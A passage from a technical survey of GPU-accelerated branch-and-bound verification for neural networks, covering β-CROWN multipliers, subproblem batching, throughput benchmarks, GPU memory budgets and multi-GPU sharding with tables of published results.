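Splitting an unstable neuron with input z creates two subproblems, called children. One contains the images with z ≥ 0 and the other contains those with z < 0. The split neuron needs no relaxation in either child, and the two children together cover every image in the parent. Xu and colleagues organise the search in *Fast and Complete* so that a GPU can work on many subproblems at once:

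1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If it is positive, stop, because the property is proved. Otherwise, put the whole problem on a list of open subproblems.
2. Take up to n open subproblems off the list.
3. Choose one unstable neuron in each and split it, which gives up to 2n children.
4. Compute lower bounds for all the children at once. For each child, also run the network on the image at which its linear bound is lowest.
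5. If one of these images has a negative margin, stop, because it is a counterexample.
6. Discard every child with a positive lower bound and put the others on the list.
7. If the list is empty, the property is proved. Otherwise, return to step 2, unless time has run out.

With n = 1, this is the ordinary sequential search. A later section covers how the verifier chooses neurons in step 3, which strongly affects the number of subproblems.

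The two-neuron example needs only two splits. The bound over the whole box is −0.5, so the verifier splits h₁ first.

- **x₁ + x₂ < 0.** Here h₁ = 0, and only h₂ needs a relaxation. Its upper line gives m ≥ 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2, which is at least 0.5 on the box. The verifier discards this child.
- **x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.** Here h₁ = x₁ + x₂, and the upper line for h₂ gives m ≥ 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. This falls to −0.5 at (1, 1), so the child stays open.

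The verifier then splits h₂ in the open child. If h₂ is active, m = 2.5 − 2x₁, and if it is inactive, m = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂. Both are at least 0.5 on the box. The search ends with three leaves instead of one for each of the four activation patterns, because one child needed no second split. All three leaves have m ≥ 0.5, so the property holds, and 0.5 is the exact minimum.

The lowest bound among the leaves is a valid lower bound for the whole problem, even if the search stops early. In the example, this bound is −0.5 after the first split and 0.5 after the second.

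A verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the neurons. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes dividing a controller's input box into tens of thousands of pieces and bounding them simultaneously on a GPU. This works well for networks with few inputs. Verifiers for image classifiers split neurons because halving the range of every MNIST pixel just once would give 2^784 boxes, which is too many to bound.

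### β-CROWN: using the split constraints

Fixing a neuron as active removes its relaxation and also excludes every image with z < 0. Plain CROWN and α-CROWN replace the ReLU with the identity but still take the minimum over the whole box, including the images with z < 0. This did no harm in the example above, but it often makes the bound too low.

Consider the problem of minimising x₁ + 0.5x₂ on the box [−1, 1]², subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Ignoring the constraint gives −1.5, at (−1, −1), a point that the constraint excludes. To take the constraint into account, choose a number β ≥ 0. Wherever the constraint holds, β(x₁ + x₂) is at least 0, so subtracting it cannot raise the value:

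x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≥ x₁ + 0.5x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂) = (1 − β)x₁ + (0.5 − β)x₂.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the box is −|1 − β| − |0.5 − β|. It is −1.5 for β = 0 and −1 for β = 0.25. For any β from 0.5 to 1 it is −0.5, the exact answer, which the original function reaches at (−1, 1). A larger β gives a worse but still valid bound, such as −2.5 for β = 2.

This β is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for replacing a constraint with a penalty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, gave every split neuron its own multiplier and built the multipliers into the backward pass. The only change comes just after the pass has crossed a ReLU layer, when A holds the coefficients of the neurons' inputs z:

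- for a neuron fixed as active, replace A_i with A_i − β_i;
- for a neuron fixed as inactive, replace A_i, which is zero at this point, with β_i.

The pass then continues to the pixels as before. A split in a deep layer constrains a quantity that itself depends on earlier unstable neurons, and the rest of the pass relaxes those neurons along with everything else. The final bound is

maximise over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and β ≥ 0: A·x + d − ε‖A‖₁,

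where A and d now depend on the slopes α and the multipliers β. Any permitted values give a sound bound, so the verifier can again stop after a few gradient steps. Wang and colleagues used 20. They also proved that if the limits l and u of the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best α and β give exactly the bound of a linear program that includes the split constraints. For fixed β, the cost grows with network size in the same way as for CROWN.

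With a single constraint, the best multiplier can be found without gradients. In the small case above, the bound is a piecewise linear function of β that bends only at 0.5 and 1, where a coefficient becomes zero. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) finds the best β exactly by sorting these bends, and handles several constraints by adjusting one multiplier at a time. In the paper's tests, this took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy, even when limited to ten simplex iterations.

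Split constraints are also necessary for completeness. Xu and colleagues show this with a network whose two neurons receive the same input x, between −1 and 1, and whose output f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0. Suppose a verifier trying to prove f ≥ 0 fixes the first neuron as inactive and the second as active. Without the split constraints, it computes f = −x and a lower bound of −1. No neuron is left to split, so the verifier can never resolve this case, even though no input fits it. Setting β₁ = 1 for the first neuron changes the coefficient of x from −1 to 0 and raises the bound to 0, which proves the property.

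If the constraints of a subproblem contradict each other by some margin, increasing the multipliers can raise the bound without limit. The verifier then discards the subproblem as proved, which is correct because it contains no images. A few gradient steps may not reveal the contradiction, but the only consequence is extra splits. *Fast and Complete*, which had no multipliers, instead called a linear-programming solver once 12,000 subproblems were open.

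Wang and colleagues saved time by computing the limits of the hidden neurons once, for the whole box, and then updating only the limits of split neurons in each subproblem. The other limits remain valid but are looser than they could be. Zhou and colleagues report that recomputing them can take 10 seconds per subproblem on a network with 6,244 hidden neurons, so a verifier that did so every time would bound very few subproblems within its time limit.

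The next table shows how much splitting and the multipliers each contribute. Wang and colleagues ran all three methods with the same code on small, adversarially trained convolutional networks, using the first 200 test images.

| Network | Radius | α-CROWN without splitting | Splitting without β | Splitting with β | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 0.3 | 14.0% | 66.0% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
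| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 2/255 | 25.0% | 33.0% | 41.5% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 21.5% | 38.5% | 46.5% | 65.0% |

On the MNIST network, splitting raised verified accuracy by 52 percentage points. Adding the multipliers raised it by another 4.5 points and cut the mean time per image from 49 to 21 seconds. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-B-Adv, the full method still left 18.5% of the images undecided.

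### What a batch can contain

The word "batch" has several meanings in this field, and they have different effects on a verifier.

In a batch of images, each image has its own box. Batching images works well for IBP, plain CROWN and certified training, where every image needs the same computation. It works less well for branch and bound, because one image may need a single bound while another needs a million. Complete verifiers therefore usually search one image at a time, and often one rival class at a time.

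Batching the coefficient rows of a backward pass across neurons or rival classes, as the previous section described, speeds up even the first bound on a single image.

Branch and bound adds batches of subproblems, which are different cases of the same image. The cases share the network's weights and differ only in their limits, slopes and multipliers, so the GPU can carry all their rows back through the network together.

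A verifier can combine these batches. The verifier in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) takes the 100 to 1,600 open subproblems with the lowest bounds and splits each in two. When it also recomputes the bounds on hidden neurons, it processes every neuron in a layer for all the new subproblems together, up to 45,000 bounds at once.

Separate CPU cores can also verify several images in parallel, each running its own independent search. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019), 16 cores each verified one property at a time. On a 20-core machine, a solver based on Gurobi needed much less time per property with four running at once than with 16, because the cores slowed each other down. Published CPU times therefore depend on how many searches shared the machine.

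### How batch size affects speed

A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units, and a single subproblem on a small network cannot use them all. Each operation also has a fixed overhead, because the CPU has to launch it and the GPU has to read the layer's weights from memory. Processing subproblems in a batch spreads this overhead across them.

Suppose that a round of bounding takes a fixed 20 milliseconds plus 0.05 milliseconds per subproblem. With one subproblem per round, the GPU bounds about 50 per second. A batch of 400 takes 40 milliseconds, or 10,000 subproblems per second. A batch of 4,000 takes 220 milliseconds, or about 18,000 per second, so making the batch ten times as large less than doubles the rate. The rate cannot exceed 20,000 per second at any batch size, because at that rate the arithmetic units are always busy.

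Each subproblem takes more arithmetic on a larger network, so the rate at which the GPU bounds subproblems levels off at a smaller batch size. GPU memory often limits batches to an even smaller size. On a 24 GB card, Wang and colleagues used batches of 4,096 subproblems for small CIFAR-10 networks and only 8 for a residual network.

A large batch can also create subproblems that a sequential search would never open. But if the property is true, the verifier has to prove every leaf, so the order doesn't matter as long as each bound and each choice of neuron depends only on the subproblem. The extra subproblems arise in three situations.

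When a counterexample exists, a sequential search may go almost straight to it. Suppose it lies ten levels down, always in the child with the lowest bound. A sequential search that follows the lowest bound makes ten splits to reach it. A verifier with a batch size of 1,024 also needs ten rounds, but if it proves none of the subproblems along the way, it splits every open one in each round, for a total of 1,023 splits. The extra splits add almost no time while the GPU has idle units, but they slow the search once it is full.

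A search starts with too few open subproblems to fill a batch. Xu and colleagues note that a verifier can fill it by splitting several neurons of one subproblem at once, which grows the tree by several levels in a single round. Splitting h₁ and h₂ together in the two-neuron example produces four leaves instead of three, because it also splits the child that was already safe.

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) uses the same loop of picking, splitting, bounding and filtering, but also derives constraints from proved subproblems to tighten later bounds. The verifier derives these constraints at the end of each round, so they cannot tighten the bounds of subproblems in the current batch.

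### The experiments that established the method

Researchers tested the first GPU verifiers of this kind on three small CIFAR-10 networks: Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (6,756). (*Fast and Complete* gives 3,756 for Deep, but its layer sizes add up to 6,756.) Each property fixes an image, a radius and one rival class, so a proof covers only one of the nine margins. The properties for Base are grouped by how long BaBSR, a verifier based on linear programs, took to solve them: easy (under 800 seconds), medium (800 to 2,400) and hard (more than 2,400).

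Xu and colleagues ran their tests in 2020 on one CPU core and a GTX 1080 Ti, with a limit of one hour per property. They used batches of 400 subproblems for Base and 200 for Wide and Deep. The previous section compared linear programs (BaBSR) with α-CROWN on the easy Base properties. The table extends that comparison to all five sets and adds the times with full batches. Both verifiers use the same rule to choose which neurons to split.

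| Properties | BaBSR, mean time (timeouts) | α-CROWN on GPU, one at a time | α-CROWN on GPU, in batches (timeouts) | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 s (0%) | 94 s | 11.9 s (0%) | 44 |
| Base, medium | 1,335 s (0%) | 362 s | 42 s (0%) | 32 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 s (35.2%) | 1,384 s | 634 s (13.0%) | 4.5 |
| Wide | 3,326 s (50.3%) | 737 s | 375 s (8.5%) | 8.9 |
| Deep | 2,855 s (54.0%) | 287 s | 81.6 s (1.6%) | 35 |

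Replacing the linear program with α-CROWN made the search 2 to 10 times faster even without batches of subproblems. Batching made it another 2 to 9 times faster. This gain is far smaller than the batch sizes of 200 and 400, partly because even a single subproblem uses some of the GPU's parallel units. Many searches are also short. An easy property on Base, for example, needed 2,589 subproblems on average, enough for only a few full batches.

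Timeouts reduce the measured speed-up on the harder sets. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the 13% of hard Base properties that timed out account for 468 seconds of the 634-second average. The speed-up on the properties that the GPU verifier solved was therefore larger than 4.5.

The GPU verifier was faster despite opening many more subproblems. On Wide it opened 53,481 per property, compared with 455 for BaBSR, but it processed about 140 per second, while BaBSR took about seven seconds each. Xu and colleagues also found a gain without α-CROWN, using an earlier GPU verifier based on Lagrangian decomposition. It took 628 seconds on the hard Base properties, about the same as α-CROWN, but 511 on Wide and 230 on Deep.

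In 2021, β-CROWN improved on these results. Wang and colleagues tested 100 properties per network on a newer GPU, an RTX 3090, in batches of 1,024 subproblems. Using the same rule as BaBSR to choose neurons, β-CROWN took an average of 226 seconds for Base, 118 for Wide and 6.1 for Deep, with timeouts of 6%, 3% and 0%. BaBSR, which uses linear programming, had taken 2,368, 2,871 and 2,751 seconds, with timeouts of 36%, 49% and 39%. β-CROWN was therefore about 10, 24 and 450 times as fast, though the times come from different machines. A better rule for choosing neurons lowered its averages to 118, 78 and 5.7 seconds.

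Part of the progress since *Fast and Complete* comes from the newer GPU, so Wang and colleagues also ran their method without the multipliers on the same hardware. The mean time rose from 118 to 164 seconds on Base and from 78 to 149 seconds on Wide.

### How much of the gain comes from the GPU

Wang and colleagues ran the same β-CROWN verifier with and without a GPU, using the better rule for choosing neurons both times. The rates in the last column are calculated from the means.

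| Network | Hardware | Mean time | Timeouts | Subproblems per property | Subproblems per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 CPU core | 249 s | 4% | 7,886 | 32 |
| Base | 16 CPU cores | 223 s | 4% | 10,271 | 46 |
| Base | RTX 3090 | 118 s | 3% | 208,018 | 1,760 |
| Wide | 1 CPU core | 178 s | 4% | 2,750 | 15 |
| Wide | 16 CPU cores | 172 s | 4% | 4,087 | 24 |
| Wide | RTX 3090 | 78 s | 2% | 116,913 | 1,490 |
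| Deep | 1 CPU core | 47.5 s | 0% | 41 | 0.9 |
| Deep | 16 CPU cores | 44.0 s | 0% | 41 | 0.9 |
| Deep | RTX 3090 | 5.7 s | 0% | 41 | 7 |

On one CPU core, the verifier was about 10 times as fast as BaBSR on Base, 16 times on Wide and 58 times on Deep. This speedup came from both a bound that takes less computation and a better choice of neurons to split. Adding the GPU made the verifier a further 2.1, 2.3 and 8.3 times as fast, respectively.

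On Base, the GPU bounded about 56 times as many subproblems per second as one CPU core, but the mean time only halved, from 249 seconds to 118. Timeouts explain much of this gap. Three of the 100 properties timed out on the GPU and four on the CPU. If each timeout counts as an hour, they add 108 seconds to the GPU's mean and 144 to the CPU's. The solved properties took an average of roughly 10 seconds on the GPU and 110 on one core, so the GPU was about ten times as fast on these.

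The GPU processed subproblems much faster but prevented only one more timeout, because the search tree grows exponentially. Each further round of splitting doubles the number of open subproblems, so a verifier that can handle 56 times as many gets less than six levels deeper. If a property needs twenty more levels, no realistic increase in throughput will be enough. Tighter bounds and better choices of which neuron to split help more in such cases, because they reduce the number of levels needed.

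For Deep, by contrast, the search needed only 41 subproblems on every machine, so it could never fill a batch of 1,024. The factor of 8.3 must therefore come mainly from computing the bounds of many neurons at once.

### Throughput in recent verifiers

By 2026, bounding subproblems in batches had become standard. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for attacks that change only a few pixels, treats batching as routine GPU practice and does not claim it as a contribution. The paper repeats some experiments with a batch size of 1 to measure how much its algorithm helps without batching.

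Ladner and colleagues report that the three leading tools in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, all used GPU-based branch and bound. All three ran on an Nvidia A10G with 24 GB of memory. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. CORA, which placed sixth, also bounds its subproblems in batches, so bounding in batches does not depend on CROWN. It encloses the possible values at each layer in zonotopes, a family of symmetric shapes with flat faces.

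Zhou and colleagues report subproblem counts and total times for small networks with input splitting, so throughput can be calculated. With a light version of their method, which shrinks the input boxes, the verifier handled about 930,000 subproblems per second on lsnc, a benchmark of neural controllers. It handled about 21,000 per second on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks and 2,300 on nn4sys, a benchmark from computer systems. On one drone-control problem, a more thorough version processed 1.1 billion subproblems in 22 hours, about 14,000 per second.

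These rates do not apply to image classifiers, where each bound takes more arithmetic and the verifier splits neurons. Wang and colleagues reached 1,500 to 1,800 per second on Base and Wide, which is a better guide for networks of that size, although their GPU dates from 2020.

A verifier that handles fewer subproblems per second can still finish sooner if it needs far fewer of them. On lsnc, the more thorough version of *Clip-and-Verify* handled about 63,000 subproblems per second, a fifteenth of the light version's rate. But it needed 5.3 million subproblems instead of 92 million and finished in 84 seconds instead of 99. On nn4sys, the same extra computation reduced the number of subproblems by only a fifth, and the total time rose from 1,194 to 2,846 seconds.

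### Verifying several images with one proof

A GPU batch still contains a separate problem for every image or subproblem. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes a verifier, BaVerLy, that instead merges several images into a single problem. If BaVerLy proves the merged problem safe, every image in it is safe, so the images don't need separate proofs.

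BaVerLy analyses each image separately up to an intermediate layer and merges them there, because images of the same class become more alike in later layers as the network discards details that don't matter for its answer. Merging the boxes of pixels directly would not work because the images are too far apart. Even the closest pair of MNIST test images differs by 0.33 in some pixel, which is more than the usual radii. A region containing both boxes would include many images that belong to neither, and some of these might be misclassified.

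The merged problem can still be harder than the separate ones. Suppose a neuron's input lies between 0.1 and 0.4 for one image and between −0.3 and −0.1 for another. The neuron is stable for each image but unstable over the merged range of −0.3 to 0.4. BaVerLy tries to avoid this by grouping images that activate similar sets of neurons. It passes each group to a mixed-integer solver, extending the exact method of Tjeng and colleagues to several images. If the proof fails, the solver identifies one image that may be unsafe. BaVerLy verifies that image alone and continues with the rest of the group, reusing results from the failed attempt to speed up both.

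BaVerLy also learns how many images to merge as it runs, which made it 2.5 times faster. On fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the images one by one. At best it was 4.1 times as fast, cutting the total time for a set of images from 24 hours to 6.

These factors measure something different from the GPU speed-ups. GPU batching computes the same bounds in less time. BaVerLy reduces the number of proofs but makes each one harder, so it saves time only if the images are similar enough. It is compared with the same kind of mixed-integer solver applied to one image at a time, and a factor of 2.3 over that baseline does not mean it is faster than a GPU verifier such as α,β-CROWN.

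## Fitting the verification into GPU memory

A GPU can bound thousands of subproblems at once only if they all fit in its memory. Most of the cards used in experiments so far have 11 GB (GTX 1080 Ti) to 24 GB (RTX 3090 and A10G). The weights of a convolutional classifier take up very little of this memory. Most of it holds the coefficients of the backward pass and the data that the verifier keeps for each subproblem.

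### What takes up the memory

CNN-7, the example used here, has five convolutional layers, two with 64 filters each and then three with 128 (*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, 2023). The third layer moves its filters two positions at a time, which halves the width and height. On CIFAR-10, the first two layers have 65,536 ReLUs each and the other three have 32,768 each. A fully connected layer adds 512, for a total of 229,888. The table assumes four bytes per number, the usual 32-bit format.

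| Item | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 17.2 million | 69 MB, once |
| Limits l and u of every ReLU | 2 × 229,888 | 1.8 MB per subproblem |
| Coefficient rows for nine margins, at the widest layer | 9 × 65,536 | 2.4 MB per subproblem |
| Slopes α for nine margins | up to 9 × 229,888 | up to 8.3 MB per subproblem |
| Gradients and optimiser data for these slopes | up to four times as many | up to 33 MB per subproblem |
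| Coefficient rows for 32,768 hidden neurons, at the widest layer | 32,768 × 65,536 | 8.6 GB per subproblem |

The optimiser data come from Adam, the default method for adjusting slopes according to the *Bound Options* page of auto_LiRPA's documentation. Adam keeps two running averages for every slope in addition to its gradient, and auto_LiRPA also saves the best slopes found so far. Each multiplier β needs the same additional values, but there is only one β per split neuron and margin, so fifty splits add only a few kilobytes.

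For a thousand subproblems, the coefficient rows of the nine margins take 2.4 GB at the widest layer, which fits easily. Optimising the slopes takes more memory, because the program must keep the rows from every layer to compute the gradients. This raises the memory for the rows from 2.4 MB per subproblem to at least 8.3 MB. Only unstable neurons need slopes, so a thousand subproblems take about 14 GB in all if a tenth of the neurons are unstable, and more than 50 GB if all of them are. Searching one rival class at a time divides the memory for rows and slopes by nine.

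Bounding the hidden neurons takes far more memory, because CROWN needs a matrix row for each of them. On CIFAR-10, when the backward pass from the third convolutional layer reaches the first, a dense matrix has 32,768 × 65,536 entries and takes 8.6 GB for a single subproblem. The upper bounds need a second matrix of the same size. The corresponding matrix for the smaller MNIST images takes 5.0 GB. Müller and colleagues left full CROWN out of their comparison because the existing GPU version ran out of memory on a 16 GB card for most of their networks.

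### Computing the limits of hidden neurons only once

Splitting a neuron can tighten the intermediate bounds (the lower and upper limits) of every neuron in later layers. After a split in the first layer of CNN-7, a full update would compute two intermediate bounds for each of 164,352 neurons, compared with nine bounds for the margins. Few such updates would fit in GPU memory at once, so GPU verifiers usually reuse the intermediate bounds from before the first split. β-CROWN does this, and it is the default in auto_LiRPA.

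Reusing old limits makes the bounds looser. Suppose again that m from the two-neuron example is the input of another ReLU in a longer network. Before any split, CROWN's lower limit for m is −0.5, so the later neuron counts as unstable. Once the verifier fixes h₁ as inactive, m is at least 0.5 and the later neuron is stably active. A verifier that still uses −0.5 relaxes that neuron anyway, with an error of up to 0.42, and may also have to split it.

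*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* measures this trade-off on the three small CIFAR-10 networks from the previous section, with 100 properties per network and a one-hour time limit. Both versions of the verifier compute bounds for the hidden layers using CROWN and an older propagation method, then keep the tighter result.

| Network | Time, limits updated after each split | Time, limits computed once | Subproblems, updated | Subproblems, computed once |
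|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 385 s | 329 s | 56,824 | 97,219 |
| Wide | 248 s | 230 s | 15,750 | 43,953 |
| Deep | 18.0 s | 11.4 s | 490 | 534 |

Computing the limits once was faster on all three networks, even though the search on Wide opened 2.8 times as many subproblems. Looser bounds explain only part of that increase, because a faster verifier also opens more subproblems within the hour on properties that time out. With either version, 7% of the properties timed out on Base and 6% on Wide. On Deep, where none timed out, the number of subproblems increased by only 9%.

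A faster kind of update reuses bounds from the first backward pass. That pass gives each hidden neuron a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the pixels, and Zhou and colleagues store these functions. Each split implies a linear constraint on the pixels, which can rule out part of the box. The verifier shrinks the box accordingly and evaluates the stored functions over the smaller box. On the network with 6,244 hidden neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full update. On CIFAR-10, the stored functions take about 25 KB per neuron, so 20,000 unstable neurons need about 0.5 GB, which all subproblems can share. The new limits are looser than those from a full update because the relaxations inside the stored functions stay the same.

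### Ways to save memory and their price

Even one pass over the hidden neurons can exceed the GPU's memory. The first remedy is to bound only the neurons that IBP leaves unstable, as GPUPoly and Luna do. If 2,000 of the 32,768 neurons in the third convolutional layer are unstable, their rows take 0.5 GB instead of 8.6 GB. However, this saves little memory if IBP leaves nearly all the neurons in the later layers unstable, as it may on a network without certified training.

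GPUPoly's other measure, storing only the window of coefficients that each neuron needs, helps on any convolutional network but requires specialised code. For the third convolutional layer, a window covers 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 outputs of the first, which reduces the 8.6 GB to 0.2 GB. The fifth layer has wider windows, and its matrix takes 1.4 GB. GPUPoly also replaces every coefficient with an interval to allow for rounding errors, which doubles the memory.

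If the matrix still does not fit, the verifier can process its rows in chunks, as GPUPoly does for larger networks. Each neuron's row is independent, so chunking doesn't change the limits. With 2,048 rows at a time, the 8.6 GB matrix becomes 16 matrices of 0.5 GB each, and the verifier makes 16 backward passes instead of one. This adds little time as long as each chunk is large enough to keep the GPU busy.

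Chunking does not combine well with optimising all slopes jointly, because the optimisation needs the slopes and gradients of every chunk at the same time. Each of the 32,768 neurons in the third layer can have its own slope for each of the 131,072 neurons below it. In the worst case, these slopes take 17 GB, not counting gradients. If all neurons in a layer share one set of slopes, the slopes take 0.5 MB. auto_LiRPA offers this option for very large models, with a warning that the bounds become slightly looser.

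IBP can also replace CROWN in the early layers. It stores two numbers per neuron, whereas a method that carries linear functions of the input forward stores two numbers per neuron for every input value, as *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) points out. For the widest layer of CNN-7, IBP needs 0.5 MB instead of 1.6 GB, but it gives looser limits in every layer after the first.

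*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* combines several of these measures to verify CNN-7 networks. Its verifier first runs IBP through the whole network, then refines the bounds of the unstable neurons with five steps of α-CROWN. To save memory, it does not optimise these bounds jointly. It computes them once per image, before any splitting, and then uses β-CROWN to bound the margins of the subproblems.

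Open subproblems can wait in the computer's main memory instead of on the GPU. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) describes a version of α,β-CROWN that stores them there and loads one batch at a time onto the GPU. Copying the 1.8 GB of limits for a batch of 1,000 CNN-7 subproblems adds about a tenth of a second over a connection that moves 20 GB per second. Main memory can fill up too. The machine that Wang and colleagues used had 64 GB, enough for the full limits of about 35,000 such subproblems. A program can save most of this space by storing only the list of splits, since all other limits are the same as at the start.

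The last resort is a smaller batch, which leaves the bounds unchanged but lowers throughput once the GPU has idle units.

### Choosing the batch size

The table of CNN-7 items gives a rough estimate, but the right batch size is hard to calculate in advance, so it is safer to measure it. On their 24 GB card, Wang and colleagues used batches of 1,024 subproblems for the ConvBig design on MNIST but only 10 on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 version has about 30% more neurons by Müller and colleagues' count. A batch of 10 leaves up to 2.4 GB for each subproblem, far more than the rows for nine margins need.

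Peak memory grows almost linearly with batch size, so two measurements are enough to predict it. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) ran branch and bound on a small fully connected MNIST network. Peak memory was 211.7 MB with a batch of 512 subproblems and 1,537.3 MB with a batch of 4,096. Each subproblem therefore uses about 0.37 MB, on top of a fixed 22 MB or so. On a 24 GB card with a fifth of the memory kept free, about 52,000 subproblems would fit.

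The following procedure works for any network:

1. Pick an image that the first bound leaves undecided, ideally one with many unstable neurons. Make sure that the first bound itself fits into memory.
2. Switch off any automatic enlargement of the batch. Run a few rounds with two small batch sizes, such as 64 and 256, until the batches are full, and record the peak memory each time.
3. Draw a line through the two points and find the batch size at which it reaches about 80% of the card's memory. PyTorch reserves more than it uses: in one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's runs it had reserved 30.9 GB at a peak use of 26.8 GB.
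4. Starting from the small batch, keep doubling the size up to this ceiling, and note how many subproblems the verifier bounds per second. Stop when another doubling gains less than about 10%.
5. Repeat the memory test on a few other images, because the number of unstable neurons varies.

In α,β-CROWN, the setting for step 4 is `batch_size` in the `solver` group, and `share_alphas` makes neurons share slopes. A MathWorks example for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks uses shared slopes and a batch size of 1,000, but those networks are too small for that batch size to be a guide for CNN-7.

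The timing of an out-of-memory error helps identify its cause. If the program fails before the first split, the hidden neurons need too much memory. Sharing slopes or using IBP for more layers might help, but a smaller batch of subproblems will not. If it fails after several rounds, the batch is probably too large, since the list of open subproblems takes time to reach the batch size. If the operating system stops the program while the GPU still has free memory, the waiting subproblems have probably filled the main memory.

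A batch that is too small slows the search without causing an error. The clearest sign is that doubling the batch barely changes the time per round. The utilisation figure in Nvidia's monitoring tool is less reliable, because it measures how much of the time the GPU is running anything, even if most of its arithmetic units are idle.

If a larger batch does not help, a profiler can show which operations take the most time. *Veriphi* (2026) profiled a program based on auto_LiRPA for almost seven hours with Nvidia's Nsight Systems. Bound propagation on the GPU took 25.8% of the time, PyTorch's handling of tensors 18.8%, auto_LiRPA's own code 12.3%, and data transfer between CPU and GPU 6.2%. The paper takes this as confirmation that the GPU does the main work, but a share of one quarter leaves considerable room for improvement. The session included training, so the shares for verification alone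 may differ.

### Spreading one verification over several GPUs

When a network is too large for one GPU, several can share its data. Vorobyov and Ilyushin added two methods for doing this, both taken from large-model training, to auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN. They tested both methods on two A40 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each.

Tensor parallelism divides the computation inside each layer. With two GPUs, each holds half the rows of one weight matrix and computes half of that layer's outputs. For the next layer, each GPU multiplies its half of the values by the matching columns of the next weight matrix, and the GPUs add up their results. They divide the coefficient matrices of the backward pass in the same way. On a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, peak memory fell from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two.

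This method can make the bounds much looser. Computing CROWN bounds for neurons inside the divided layers would require communication at every step, so the program uses IBP for them instead. With one pair of divided layers, the bounds matched those from a single GPU to within rounding error. With two pairs they differed by 2.5 to 5.6, and with three pairs by more than 700. The bounds were still sound, but a lower bound that is several hundred too low is too loose to prove robustness.

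Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) divides only the storage of the weights. With two GPUs, each keeps half of every weight matrix. The GPUs assemble the complete matrix just before computing a layer and delete the assembled copy afterwards. Each GPU therefore performs the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, and the bounds are identical to the last bit. Both GPUs do the whole computation, so adding the second reduces the memory needed on each but doesn't make the verification faster.

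For d square layers of width h on P GPUs, with C coefficient matrices in memory at once, Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak as follows:

- one GPU: (d + C)h² numbers
- tensor parallelism: (d + C)h²/P on each GPU
- FSDP: (d/P + 1 + C)h² on each GPU

In the FSDP formula, the 1 stands for the matrix currently assembled, and C is not divided. The next table gives their measurements for FSDP with CROWN on wide, fully connected networks.

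| Network | Before bounding, one GPU | Before bounding, each of two | Peak, one GPU | Peak, each of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of width 4,096 | 2,272 MB | 417 MB | 3,800 MB | 2,527 MB |
| 4 layers of width 8,192 | 8,760 MB | 1,594 MB | 14,759 MB | 9,782 MB |
| 8 layers of width 4,096 | 9,721 MB | 930 MB | 16,726 MB | 10,232 MB |

The memory in use before bounding fell by 80 to 90%, and the peak by 34 to 39%. Halving the weights cannot explain a saving of more than 50%. Eight square layers of width 4,096 have only about 0.5 GB of weights, so weights took up little of the 9.7 GB used on the single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference to buffers that auto_LiRPA sets up on one GPU and their version avoids. Much of the saving might therefore be possible on a single GPU. At widths of 1,024 or less, the peak did not fall noticeably.

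During branch and bound, FSDP did not reduce peak memory per GPU on the small MNIST network. With a batch of 4,096, the peak was 1,537 MB on one GPU and 1,541 MB on each of two. The weights took only 1.5 MB, while the α tensors, which hold the slopes, took about 1.5 GB. Early runs seemed to show a 27-fold advantage for FSDP, but the single-GPU version had been enlarging its batches automatically. The advantage disappeared once both versions handled the same number of subproblems per round.

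The results on two residual networks for CIFAR-100 were similar. Peak memory per GPU fell from 960 to 930 MB on the medium network. It rose slightly on the large one, from 4,611 to 4,642 MB, because the α tensors took more than 4 GB and the weights only 95 MB. The verifier proved the property on the large network with α-CROWN alone, before any splitting. Vorobyov and Ilyushin call this the first complete result under FSDP for a convolutional network from the competition. The verifier also proved the property on a single GPU with slightly less memory, so the result shows that the method works on convolutional layers, but it does not extend what can be verified.

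They next propose dividing the α tensors themselves. Each subproblem in branch and bound has its own slopes, so giving each GPU half of the subproblems would divide the tensors and also share the work. This would not help with the first bound on an image, because there is only one problem then. For a whole MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set, if each image can be verified on one GPU, it is simplest to give each GPU different images, which requires no communication between GPUs.

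## Reducing the number of subproblems

Each level of splitting can double the number of subproblems, so a GPU that bounds them 1,000 times as fast lets the verifier go only about ten levels deeper in the same time. A method that lets the verifier stop ten levels earlier on every branch gives the same speedup without new hardware.

Most methods for reducing the number of subproblems add work to each one. A method that doubles the time per subproblem reduces the total time only if it cuts the number of subproblems by more than half, which in a full tree means removing more than one level.

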